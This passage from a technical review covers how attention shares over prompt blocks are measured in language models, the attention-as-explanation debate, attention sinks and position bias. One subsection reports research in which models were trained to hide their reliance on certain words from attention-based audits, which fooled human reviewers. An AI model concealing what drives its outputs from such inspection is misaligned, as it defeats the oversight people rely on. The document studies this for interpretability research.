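$$\frac{\sum_{\ell}\bar{m}_B^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_C \bar{m}_C^{(\ell)}} = \frac{0.08 + 0.12}{0.10 + 0.60} \approx 29\%$$

If the rest of the block attention in both layers went to the source code, knowledge would score the same as code by the first method and far lower by the second.

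The first method counts every layer equally when measuring how attention divides among the blocks, even a layer that barely attends to them. The second gives more influence to layers with more attention on the blocks. The second seems the better default for measuring where attention went overall, while the first suits questions about the typical layer. The same choice arises when combining heads or averaging over prompts.

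### Three published definitions

Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, define a Context Reliance Score for detecting answers that conflict with the supplied context. For each head, they add up the weights on the context from the position that predicts the next token. The question and the answer so far stay in the denominator. They then convert the resulting share $p$ with a logit:

$$\text{CRS} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

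The logit turns a share of 50% into 0, and the 20% share for knowledge in the four-block example into −1.39. It stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, which is useful for the classifier that uses the scores. The classifier takes statistics from every head separately instead of averaging over heads or layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 9,216 statistics.

Despite its name, the score is an attention share, and calculating it doesn't involve testing what happens without the context. The definition also puts the context at the start of the input, so if the first token is an attention sink, the attention it collects counts as reliance on the context.

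Shbita and colleagues use three ratios. Write $A$ for the total attention on a set of text spans, $I_t$ and $I_d$ for the target and distractor instructions, and $D_t$ and $D_d$ for the target and distractor data. The Instruction Focus Ratio and Data Attention Score are

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{A(I_t)}{A(I_t)+A(I_d)} \qquad \text{DAS} = \frac{A(D_t)}{A(D_t)+A(D_d)}$$

and leakage is the share of attention on distractors of either kind:

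$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{A(I_d)+A(D_d)}{A(\text{all labelled spans})}$$

The denominator of LEAK includes delimiters and other structural text, which the focus ratios leave out. A model could therefore lower its leakage by attending more to delimiters, without getting better at separating targets from distractors. The focus ratios avoid this problem, but they depend on the number and length of the distractors. With three equally long instructions in the prompt, evenly spread attention gives an IFR of 33%.

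Some of the published values are hard to reconcile with the LEAK formula. In one example at layer 31, the conventionally trained model put 47.5% of its span attention on one distractor instruction and 21.8% on another, so leakage should be at least 69%, but the reported value is 49.9%. For the specially trained model, the formula gives about 18%, but the reported value is 9.9%. The calculation may have used a larger denominator than the formula does. The specially trained model leaks much less by both the formula and the reported values, but the size of the reported values evidently depends on a detail missing from the formula.

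Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, wanted to know whether telling a model which two of 18 documents to use would move its attention towards them. They read the attention of the first answer token, averaged it over heads and over the tokens in each document, and divided by the total over documents only. With $\bar{m}_d^{(\ell)}$ as the head-averaged attention on document $d$ in layer $\ell$, the share is

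$$s_d^{(\ell)} = \frac{\bar{m}_d^{(\ell)}/|d|}{\sum_{d'} \bar{m}_{d'}^{(\ell)}/|d'|}$$

They computed this with and without the instruction and subtracted. In the four-block example, the formula gives the code and knowledge blocks 15% each, the control block 23% and the explanation block 46%. The knowledge block's share therefore falls from 50% to 15% with no change in the underlying weights.

This design suits its purpose because comparing the same documents under two conditions cancels much of the effect of length and position, and leaving out other text isolates shifts in attention between documents. It can't show whether the documents as a group gained or lost attention. Zhang and colleagues also selected the 100 prompts, prioritizing cases where the instruction turned a wrong answer into a right one and leaving out cases where it did the reverse. The increase they report for the needed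 documents therefore describes prompts where the instruction helped or did no harm.

One chart shows the results by layer and another shows them by head, and the two differ in whether normalizing or averaging comes first. For the layer chart, attention is normalized separately in each layer, and each document's label gives the average of those normalized values. For the head chart, raw attention is averaged over layers 1 to 26 and then normalized. A document's overall figure can therefore differ between the charts, as in the two-layer example.

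| | Context Reliance Score | LLMON ratios | Per-document shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query position | each position that predicts an answer token | final generated token | first answer token |
| Tokens in a block | summed | summed | averaged |
| Heads | kept separate | pooled within a layer | averaged, or shown separately |
| Layers | kept separate | reported one by one | reported one by one, or averaged over 1–26 |
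| Denominator | all available positions | competing spans (IFR, DAS) or all labelled spans (LEAK) | documents only |

A value of 60% on one of these measures has no fixed equivalent on another. To make a share interpretable, a paper needs to give the exact query positions, state whether it used weights from before or after the softmax, and write out the formula in the order the code follows. It should also state how it numbers layers. In little space, it can also report the length of each block, which lets readers convert sums to means, and the total attention outside the blocks in each layer, which lets them convert normalized shares to raw ones.

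## What did the dispute over attention as explanation settle?

By 2019, many researchers were presenting attention weights as explanations of their models' predictions, usually as heatmaps with the heavily weighted words in darker colours. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights do explain predictions, which as far as they knew nobody had formally evaluated. Four more experimental papers on the question appeared the same year.

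Most of the models in these papers were text classifiers, far simpler than today's language models. A recurrent network processes the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word that also contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors, and passes the total to a final layer that makes a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each prediction has one set of weights, so researchers didn't have to decide how to combine weights from different heads and layers.

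### Attention against other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained such models on film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news articles, hospital discharge notes, and tasks that pair a text with a question or a second sentence. They ranked the words in each test example by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. The gradient ranking orders words by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out ranking orders them by how much the output changes when each word is removed.

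They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for some of the tasks.

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sports posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
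| Discharge notes (no diabetes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The correlations for recurrent models were positive but mostly weak. A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was much better for the simpler model in the last column, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was weaker in the recurrent models because the recurrent network mixes words together before the attention layer.

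"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledged that Kendall's τ gives the order of unimportant words as much influence as the order of important ones, which adds noise. But this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, gradients and leave-one-out scores still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more.

### Different weights, same prediction

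Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. They first randomly shuffled each example's weights 100 times. The median change in the output was often tiny, even when one word had most of the attention.

Next, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In its simplest form, with $a$ as the original weights and $a'$ as the new ones, the search solves

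$$\max_{a'} \ \text{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(a'), \hat{y}(a)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with no words in common. Total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output $\hat{y}$, which for a two-class model is the change in the predicted probability. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

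The search often found attention weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive either way. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the prediction, so a heatmap of the original weights is misleading.

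Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In an independent study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They tested models that classified topics or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. Some of these models apply the final attention layer to sentences rather than words, so they are the closest match in this dispute to a prompt made of blocks. The documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences.

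For these models, Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the most attention to removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in roughly 1% to 3%. The largest weight was therefore informative, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough.

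They also removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer removals, the attention ranking has not identified the smallest set of items that the decision depends on. They tried ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models that mix in context before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

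Models with recurrent networks often kept their decisions until a large fraction of the items, and sometimes nearly all of them, had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner when each word's vector included only its close neighbours, and sooner still when it included no context. In the models without context, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

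Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each example, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. Alternatives are also easy to find, because a typical film review in the data has 179 words, each with its own weight, and a two-class model combines these weights into one output number.

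Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word and retrained the model. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. They dropped these two datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to measure how much the weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking, but weights that change with the random seed are also a weak explanation of a model's predictions.

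The third test took the weights from a trained recurrent model and gave them to a simpler model that sees each word without context. If the weights mark important words, they should help the simpler model. The fourth trained a whole new recurrent model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the base model $b$ while using different attention, with the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

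Here $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the two models' attention weights, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ. A higher $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the new model to attend elsewhere. The table combines F1 scores from these tests. "Diverted" refers to the attention of models trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
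|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, diverted attention | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| No context, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| No context, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| No context, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
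| No context, diverted weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the ordinary recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights contain real information about which words matter. It did much worse with the diverted weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the diverted weights aren't equally good explanations.

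The results on long film reviews also support the other side, however. The recurrent model with diverted attention scored 0.905, as well as the original, but the simpler model's score fell to 0.700 when it was given the same weights. The recurrent model must have been getting information about important words from the vectors at other positions. Its attention weights were therefore a poor guide to which words it used, even though it had produced those weights itself.

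Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that models can make similar predictions with different attention weights, and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation. They also found that diverting attention across a whole dataset usually changes predictions more than the searches on individual examples had suggested. On the Diabetes dataset, F1 stayed at 0.775 with moderately different weights but fell to 0.690 with very different ones.

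### Tasks that need attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that text classification was the wrong task for testing whether attention explains a model's output. Training with equal attention weights lowered their classifiers' accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. It reduced accuracy by 41.8 points on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. An English–German translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 10.4 points from 31.3.

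These drops show that attention was necessary, but the SNLI result is weaker support for heatmaps than it looks. In the model's equations, the second sentence affects the prediction only by changing the weights on the first. When the weights were made equal, the second sentence could no longer affect the prediction, and accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment doesn't show that the words with the largest weights mattered most.

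### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can depend on words that receive almost no attention. They chose a set of "impermissible" words $I$ and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} a_j\Big)$$

The sum is the attention share of the chosen words. The penalty is near zero when this share is small and grows without limit as the share approaches 1.

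In one task, Pruthi and colleagues effectively used a prompt with two blocks. Each input joined a film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the model had to judge the review's sentiment. BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, got 90.8% right after ordinary training and 50.4% without the review. The researchers prevented attention between the two blocks and penalized whichever head attended most to the review. The largest share of attention any head gave the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%, and accuracy stayed above 90%.

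Smaller models couldn't always do this. On the same task, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. But when it identified gender in biographies that the researchers had labelled by their pronouns, its accuracy stayed at 100% while attention to the pronouns fell from 96.8% to almost zero. When Pruthi and colleagues set those weights to zero, the model still got over 99% right, because the recurrent network had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model that couldn't copy information between positions made the pronouns' vectors longer instead, so that a tiny weight still had a large effect.

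They also showed three graduate students attention heatmaps from models that relied partly on gender to classify people as physicians or surgeons. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown ordinary attention, but none when shown the manipulated attention.

The manipulation shows that a low attention share can't rule out reliance, even if an auditor checks every head. Because it was deliberate, it doesn't show that ordinary training leads to low attention on context a model uses.

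### The argument against attention, premise by premise

Put together, the case against attention as explanation has four premises:

1. Attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and they often don't.
2. If weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction, and often they don't.
3. A heatmap assigns each weight to a word, but the model applies it to a vector that mixes several words.
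4. A model can rely on a word while giving it almost no attention.

Critics of the premise that attention should agree with other measures usually reply that those measures aren't ground truth, which Jain and Wallace also say. Chaszczewicz cites work by Neely and colleagues from 2021 that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. If so, disagreement with one of them proves little. This reply works better for gradients than for leave-one-out scores, which directly measure reliance on a single word, although they miss words that duplicate each other. It also doesn't address Serrano and Smith's removal test, which uses gradients only to pick a smaller set and then checks whether removing that set changes the decision.

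The premise about alternative weights is weaker. Even if a second set of weights would have given the same answer, the first set may still have contributed to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one. Pruthi and colleagues add that nobody would ever see the alternative weights as explanations, because the model doesn't produce them. The experiment does show that the prediction didn't depend on the exact weights. It doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the word "waste", since the vector for "was" may also contain information about "waste". Testing that requires changing the text.

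Both sides came to agree that heatmaps of attention over the original words are misleading as explanations, because recurrent models and transformers both mix information across words. Lead authors from the two sides made this point together in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They propose using attention or gradients only to pick out a short passage, then training a second model that sees nothing else. The passage is then a faithful account of what the second model had to work with, even if the scores that selected it were poor, but it isn't necessarily faithful to the first model.

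The deception experiments prove that a model can rely on words that get almost no attention, but nobody in the dispute showed how often this happens without deliberate training. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) caution against any "one-size-fits-all" answer, because attention did better on some tasks and datasets than on others.

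### Methods built for the question

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had overlooked an obvious alternative to attention, saliency methods. The participants mostly wanted to know which input words were responsible for a prediction, and saliency methods had already been designed to estimate this. These methods follow the whole calculation from input to output, which attention weights don't. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers tested attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead.

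One such method multiplies the gradient by the input. Adding up the scores over a block $B$ gives

$$S(B) = \sum_{j \in B} \nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$ when it enters the model and $f$ is the output of interest, such as the score for "Yes". The gradient alone measures only sensitivity, while multiplying by the input estimates how much the token actually contributed. If the output is $3x$ and $x$ happens to be 0, the sensitivity is 3 but the contribution is 0. Unlike an attention share, $S(B)$ can be negative, so it can represent a block that pushed the model away from its answer.

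Bastings and Filippova make a good case that saliency methods are designed to measure the right thing, but this doesn't mean they measure it accurately. They don't endorse a particular method, and they warn that deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which may by itself change the output. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues on image classifiers, in which only two of the saliency methods fully passed. The others produced similar-looking maps even for models with randomized weights or models trained on random labels.

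They also limit their argument to developers who want faithful explanations of individual predictions. Attention might still be useful for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster or studying what attention heads do.

### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

Some of these objections are weaker for block shares in a modern language model. The classifiers often didn't need learned attention, but in an ordinary transformer a block can affect later positions only through attention. Noise from hundreds of unimportant words also matters less when the ranking contains only four blocks.

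Mixing between neighbouring words matters less as well, because neighbours usually belong to the same block. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found that most of the context in BERT's vectors came from nearby words. But their main experiments used sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens, so they are weak evidence about prompts with thousands.

Mixing between blocks is a bigger problem in decoders than in the recurrent classifiers, which had one attention layer after one round of mixing, because a decoder mixes information at every layer. Most block shares add up attention to positions across layers. Brunner and colleagues criticize this kind of sum because a position may represent a different mixture of inputs in each layer.

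The argument from alternative weights also gets a stronger mathematical form. Brunner and colleagues showed that when the text is long enough, infinitely many sets of weights give *exactly* the same head output. Suppose we add an adjustment $\delta_j$ to the weight on each position $j$. The output and the total weight stay the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

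If the value vectors $v_j$ have $d_v$ entries, these are $d_v + 1$ equations. With $n$ positions to adjust, at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent adjustments satisfy them. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough adjustment keeps them positive. For 2,000 tokens and value vectors with 128 entries, there are at least 1,871 independent adjustments at a single query position.

Some changes to attention weights shift attention between blocks without changing the head's output. In the earlier six-token example, "risk" and the start marker both had a value of 0, so moving the weight on "risk" to the start marker cuts the knowledge block's share from 46% to 12% but leaves the output at 0.82.

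The earlier reply still applies, since a model computes one set of weights and may be unable to produce most of the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when the analysis includes the softmax calculation, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. But the mathematics shows that part of a share can be weight that doesn't affect the head's output.

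Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting this part to get "effective attention". In BERT, its correlation with ordinary attention fell as texts grew from 64 to 128 tokens, and it lacked ordinary attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective attention can be negative, so it doesn't divide into shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

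Redundancy is at least as serious a problem for overlapping prompt blocks like VulTriage's as it was for the sentences in Serrano and Smith's experiments. None of the 2019 experiments used a large decoder model with a long prompt, and more recent tests on such models have given mixed results.

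## What draws attention to a block besides its relevance?

A block's attention share depends partly on factors other than its content, such as its position in the prompt and its formatting. The largest of these effects comes from attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies of attention sinks, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token of a typical prompt.

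In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight is above 0.3. The table gives the percentage of such heads for three kinds of input.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |
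| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |

Most of the sinks remain when the text is gibberish, so they can't depend much on meaning. They disappear from three of the models when the input is one token repeated, because every position then has the same vector. The percentages also tend to fall as texts get longer, so they may be lower for a prompt with thousands of tokens.

### Why softmax leads to sinks

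Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score $s_j$ changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it can't avoid attending to the prompt by giving every token a low score. The first token is a convenient place to put that weight because its value vector is usually small, so a large weight on it adds little to the residual stream.

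Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one comes just before the query position, and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker. In a text without apostrophes, the head is in effect switched off, but its weight would still count as strong attention to the start marker in an average over heads.

Two experiments support this explanation. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that computes each weight separately, so the weights needn't sum to 1. Sinks did not emerge in models with up to a billion parameters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with a gate that can turn down each head's output. When the gate depended on the model's current representation of the text, the proportion of heads with sinks fell from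 46.0% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text equally well. A gate with a fixed setting for each head only reduced the proportion to 41.3%.

Sinks may also help by limiting how much information moves between positions. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected Gemma's other vectors much more if they had removed the start marker. This fits the idea of a switched-off head, since a head that attends to a sink moves little information.

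Some newer models have gates or learned softmax terms that reduce sinks. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash among them. Raw attention shares are therefore hard to compare across models, since a block may get a larger share in one model only because that model has weaker sinks.

### How the first token becomes a sink

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while the output at later positions is usually a weighted average of several value vectors. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this averaging reduces the variance of the later outputs and leaves the first one as an outlier. In Llama 2 7B, a few unusually strong neurons in an early feed-forward sublayer respond to the outlier and write very large values into a few entries of the first token's residual stream.

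Before the next attention sublayer, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. The first token's enormous entries dominate this calculation, so its other entries shrink to almost nothing. The token therefore ends up with nearly the same vector, and nearly the same key, whatever word it is. In many heads, queries from later positions match this key better than any other.

To test the first step, Li and colleagues blocked a token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and the token became a sink. Amplifying the variance of that token's attention output had the same effect, but just making the output vector longer did not.

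Sun and colleagues placed each item in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Qwen3-8B, 151,830 of 151,936 items developed the enormous values. The values appear in the feed-forward sublayer of layer 7, and the model cancels them in its last two layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, similarly trace the values to one layer in each model they studied and find that sinks emerge in the next layer.

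This matters for VulTriage because Tang and colleagues examined layers 9 to 26 of Qwen3-8B, and the first token has these enormous values in all of those layers.

Sinks don't require such large values, though. When Sun and colleagues replaced the usual rescaling with a different function, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 153, but the proportion of heads with sinks rose from 46% to 61%. An analyst who wants to know whether a model has sinks should therefore look at the attention weights directly.

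### Sinks inside and outside a block

As Shi and colleagues point out, Qwen3-4B doesn't add a special start token, so the first token of the prompt becomes the sink. VulTriage's template opens with a sentence about the model's role as a security engineer, which probably keeps the sink out of the four blocks. A prompt that opened with the source code would put the sink inside the code block.

In the earlier four-block example, the code had 20% of the four blocks' attention and knowledge had 50%. Suppose the code's first token is also a sink that receives another 0.45 of the attention. The code's total rises from 0.08 to 0.53, which is 62% of the blocks' attention, and knowledge's share falls to 24%.

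A sink outside the blocks causes a different problem if it stays in the denominator. It shrinks every block's share, which can distort comparisons across layers. Suppose the sink grows from 45% to 80% of all attention in a deeper layer, while the rest divides in the same proportions as before. The knowledge block's share of all attention falls from 20% to about 7%. A chart by layer would suggest that the model relies less on the knowledge block in the deeper layer, even though the block's share of the non-sink attention is the same.

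Dropping the first token doesn't remove every sink. Sun and colleagues found that periods and newlines can become sinks in a similar way, because they attend heavily to themselves in the early layers and so largely avoid the averaging. Su and colleagues report that other tokens with little meaning can be sinks too. Source code contains many newlines, and VulTriage's control information consists of short template sentences full of periods and semicolons. Not all of these tokens will be sinks, but even one strong sink could account for much of a block's attention share.

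One way to find sinks is to set a threshold. Su and colleagues give a rule that flags token $j$ if the total attention it receives from all $L$ positions is more than $\tau$ times the average token's total. Each position's weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1 and the rule becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij} > \tau$$

One study reportedly flagged tokens that received more than $\tau$ times the average attention per token, with $\tau$ set to 1,000. In a 2,000-token prompt, this flags a token only if it receives more than half of all the attention, and in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer it can't flag anything. The threshold should therefore depend on the length of the prompt.

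No attention threshold can separate sinks from tokens that get a lot of attention for good reason, such as the name of the variable that overflows. Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between its attention and its information, so identifying one requires judging how informative the token is. Changing the surrounding text can help, since a sink should keep most of its weight when the question changes, unlike a relevant variable name. It also makes sense to report the shares with and without the suspected sinks.

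### Position in a list of documents

Sinks are single tokens, but position also affects how much attention whole documents get. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, studied this in Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, using prompts with a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They averaged the attention per token in each document over all layers and heads, and found a U-shaped pattern in which documents near the start and end received the most. The pattern remained when they shuffled the documents.

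Relevance still mattered. The tenth document received more attention when it contained the answer than when a random document was in its place. Hsieh and colleagues therefore modelled the attention on document $d$ at position $k$ as a sum:

$$\text{Attn}(d, k) = \text{rel}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

If this model is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be about the same wherever they are placed. Differences measured at pairs of positions had a rank correlation of 0.76, which is decent support for such a simple model.

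They then put a dummy document at each position, measured the attention it received, and subtracted that from the attention the real document received there. When the document containing the answer was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it in the top three only 21% of the time, barely better than the 15% expected by chance. After the subtraction, this rose to 68%. Relevance clearly affected the attention weights, but the effect of position mostly hid its influence.

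### The attention basin

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in 10 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and InternLM families. They measured the average attention from the tokens of the user's question to each document. Documents at the start and end of the list again received more attention than those in the middle, a U-shape they call the attention basin.

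Yi and colleagues tested whether the U-shaped attention pattern depends on position in the text or on the structure of the list. They removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" from prompts with 20 documents, and the U-shape disappeared. The documents were still in the same places, so position alone can't explain the pattern. They conclude that models treat the documents as a set and give more attention to those at its start and end.

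That may be right, but the experiment removed the labels, punctuation and capitals all at once. Periods can be attention sinks, so deleting them could change the pattern even if the model doesn't represent a set. Lowercase text without punctuation is also unusual, and the model may process it differently. Removing the three features one at a time would help show which matters.

Position can also matter less than relevance. For questions that required combining facts from several documents, Yi and colleagues report average attention scores across nine models. With the documents in random order, relevant ones scored 0.0222 and irrelevant ones 0.0058, nearly a fourfold difference. Moving the relevant documents to favoured positions raised their score by only about 6%, to 0.0236. Position seems to have mattered much more in the Vicuna experiment, which had up to 20 documents and put the answer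 in the worst place.

### Recency, and whether models use what they attend to

Attention also favours recent tokens. Su and colleagues report that in Llama 2 7B, the first two layers attend mostly to nearby text, and strong attention to the first token starts after those layers. When an analyst reads attention from the end of the prompt, the last block gets extra attention because it is nearby.

A model may make more use of text in positions that draw extra attention, so the extra attention isn't necessarily a measurement error. Hsieh and colleagues examined 712 questions that Vicuna got wrong and identified the document whose wording was closest to each answer. This document was in the half that received more attention in 74% of cases. They also found that shifting the model's attention to offset the position effect raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the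 middle.

Yi and colleagues gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the relevant documents received the most attention. They then used placeholder documents to measure which positions received the most attention in each model, and found that about 400 samples were enough. They put the most relevant of five retrieved documents in those positions. The table shows the average accuracy of the 10 models on two sets of questions with this order and with simpler ones.

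| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| Most relevant where attention is highest | 44.72% | 34.72% |

Ordering by attention did best, but on the second dataset it beat putting the most relevant document last by only 0.2 points. Putting the most relevant documents at both ends helped little or not at all. If models always made more use of documents that received more attention, a U-shaped attention pattern should have made this strategy work well. These results are better evidence for a recency effect on answers than for an equal advantage at both ends.

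### Four blocks in a fixed order

VulTriage's prompts always present the code first, then the control information, the knowledge and the explanation. Using the additive model, and adding a term for length, the attention on block $B$ would be

$$m_B = r_B + b_{k(B)} + g(|B|)$$

where $r_B$ is the effect of the content, $b_{k(B)}$ the effect of the block's position and $g(|B|)$ the effect of its length. If every prompt has the same order, each block has only one position. Adding 0.05 to $r_B$ and subtracting 0.05 from $b_{k(B)}$ would then predict exactly the same data, so no number of prompts can separate content from position. Length varies somewhat between prompts, but it also varies with the content, since longer functions tend to be more complicated.

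Position may explain some of the pattern that Tang and colleagues found. The code and explanation, which are the first and last blocks, received relatively more attention in the early layers. Yi and colleagues argue that position matters most in shallow layers, and in their tests the shallowest layers gave the best guide to ordering documents. The match isn't exact, because the "early" group in VulTriage starts at layer 9. Still, position offers an alternative to the conclusion that the model first attends to the program and its explanation because of what they contain.

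The knowledge block received the most attention overall, but it comes third in the prompt, so being at an edge can't explain this. The explanation might be its length, the formatting of its catalogue entries, or its relevance.

### Rotating the order

The simplest control for position is to run each prompt with the blocks in different orders and average the results. Four orders are enough to put every block in every position once. In the following set, each block also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which isn't true of a simple rotation.

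| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | code | control | explanation | knowledge |
| 2 | control | knowledge | code | explanation |
| 3 | knowledge | explanation | control | code |
| 4 | explanation | code | knowledge | control |

If the additive model holds, every block gets the same average position effect, so the differences between blocks no longer depend on position. The section labels should move with their blocks and be renumbered, and the opening instructions should stay in place so that the first token doesn't change.

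Averaging over orders doesn't correct for length or for sinks inside a block. It also changes the computation. In run 3, the model processes the knowledge before the code, so the vectors for the knowledge can't contain any comparison with the code. The average then describes a mixture of four prompts, at least three of which differ from the one in actual use, so the results for each order are worth reporting too. If knowledge ranks first in all four, position probably doesn't explain its lead.

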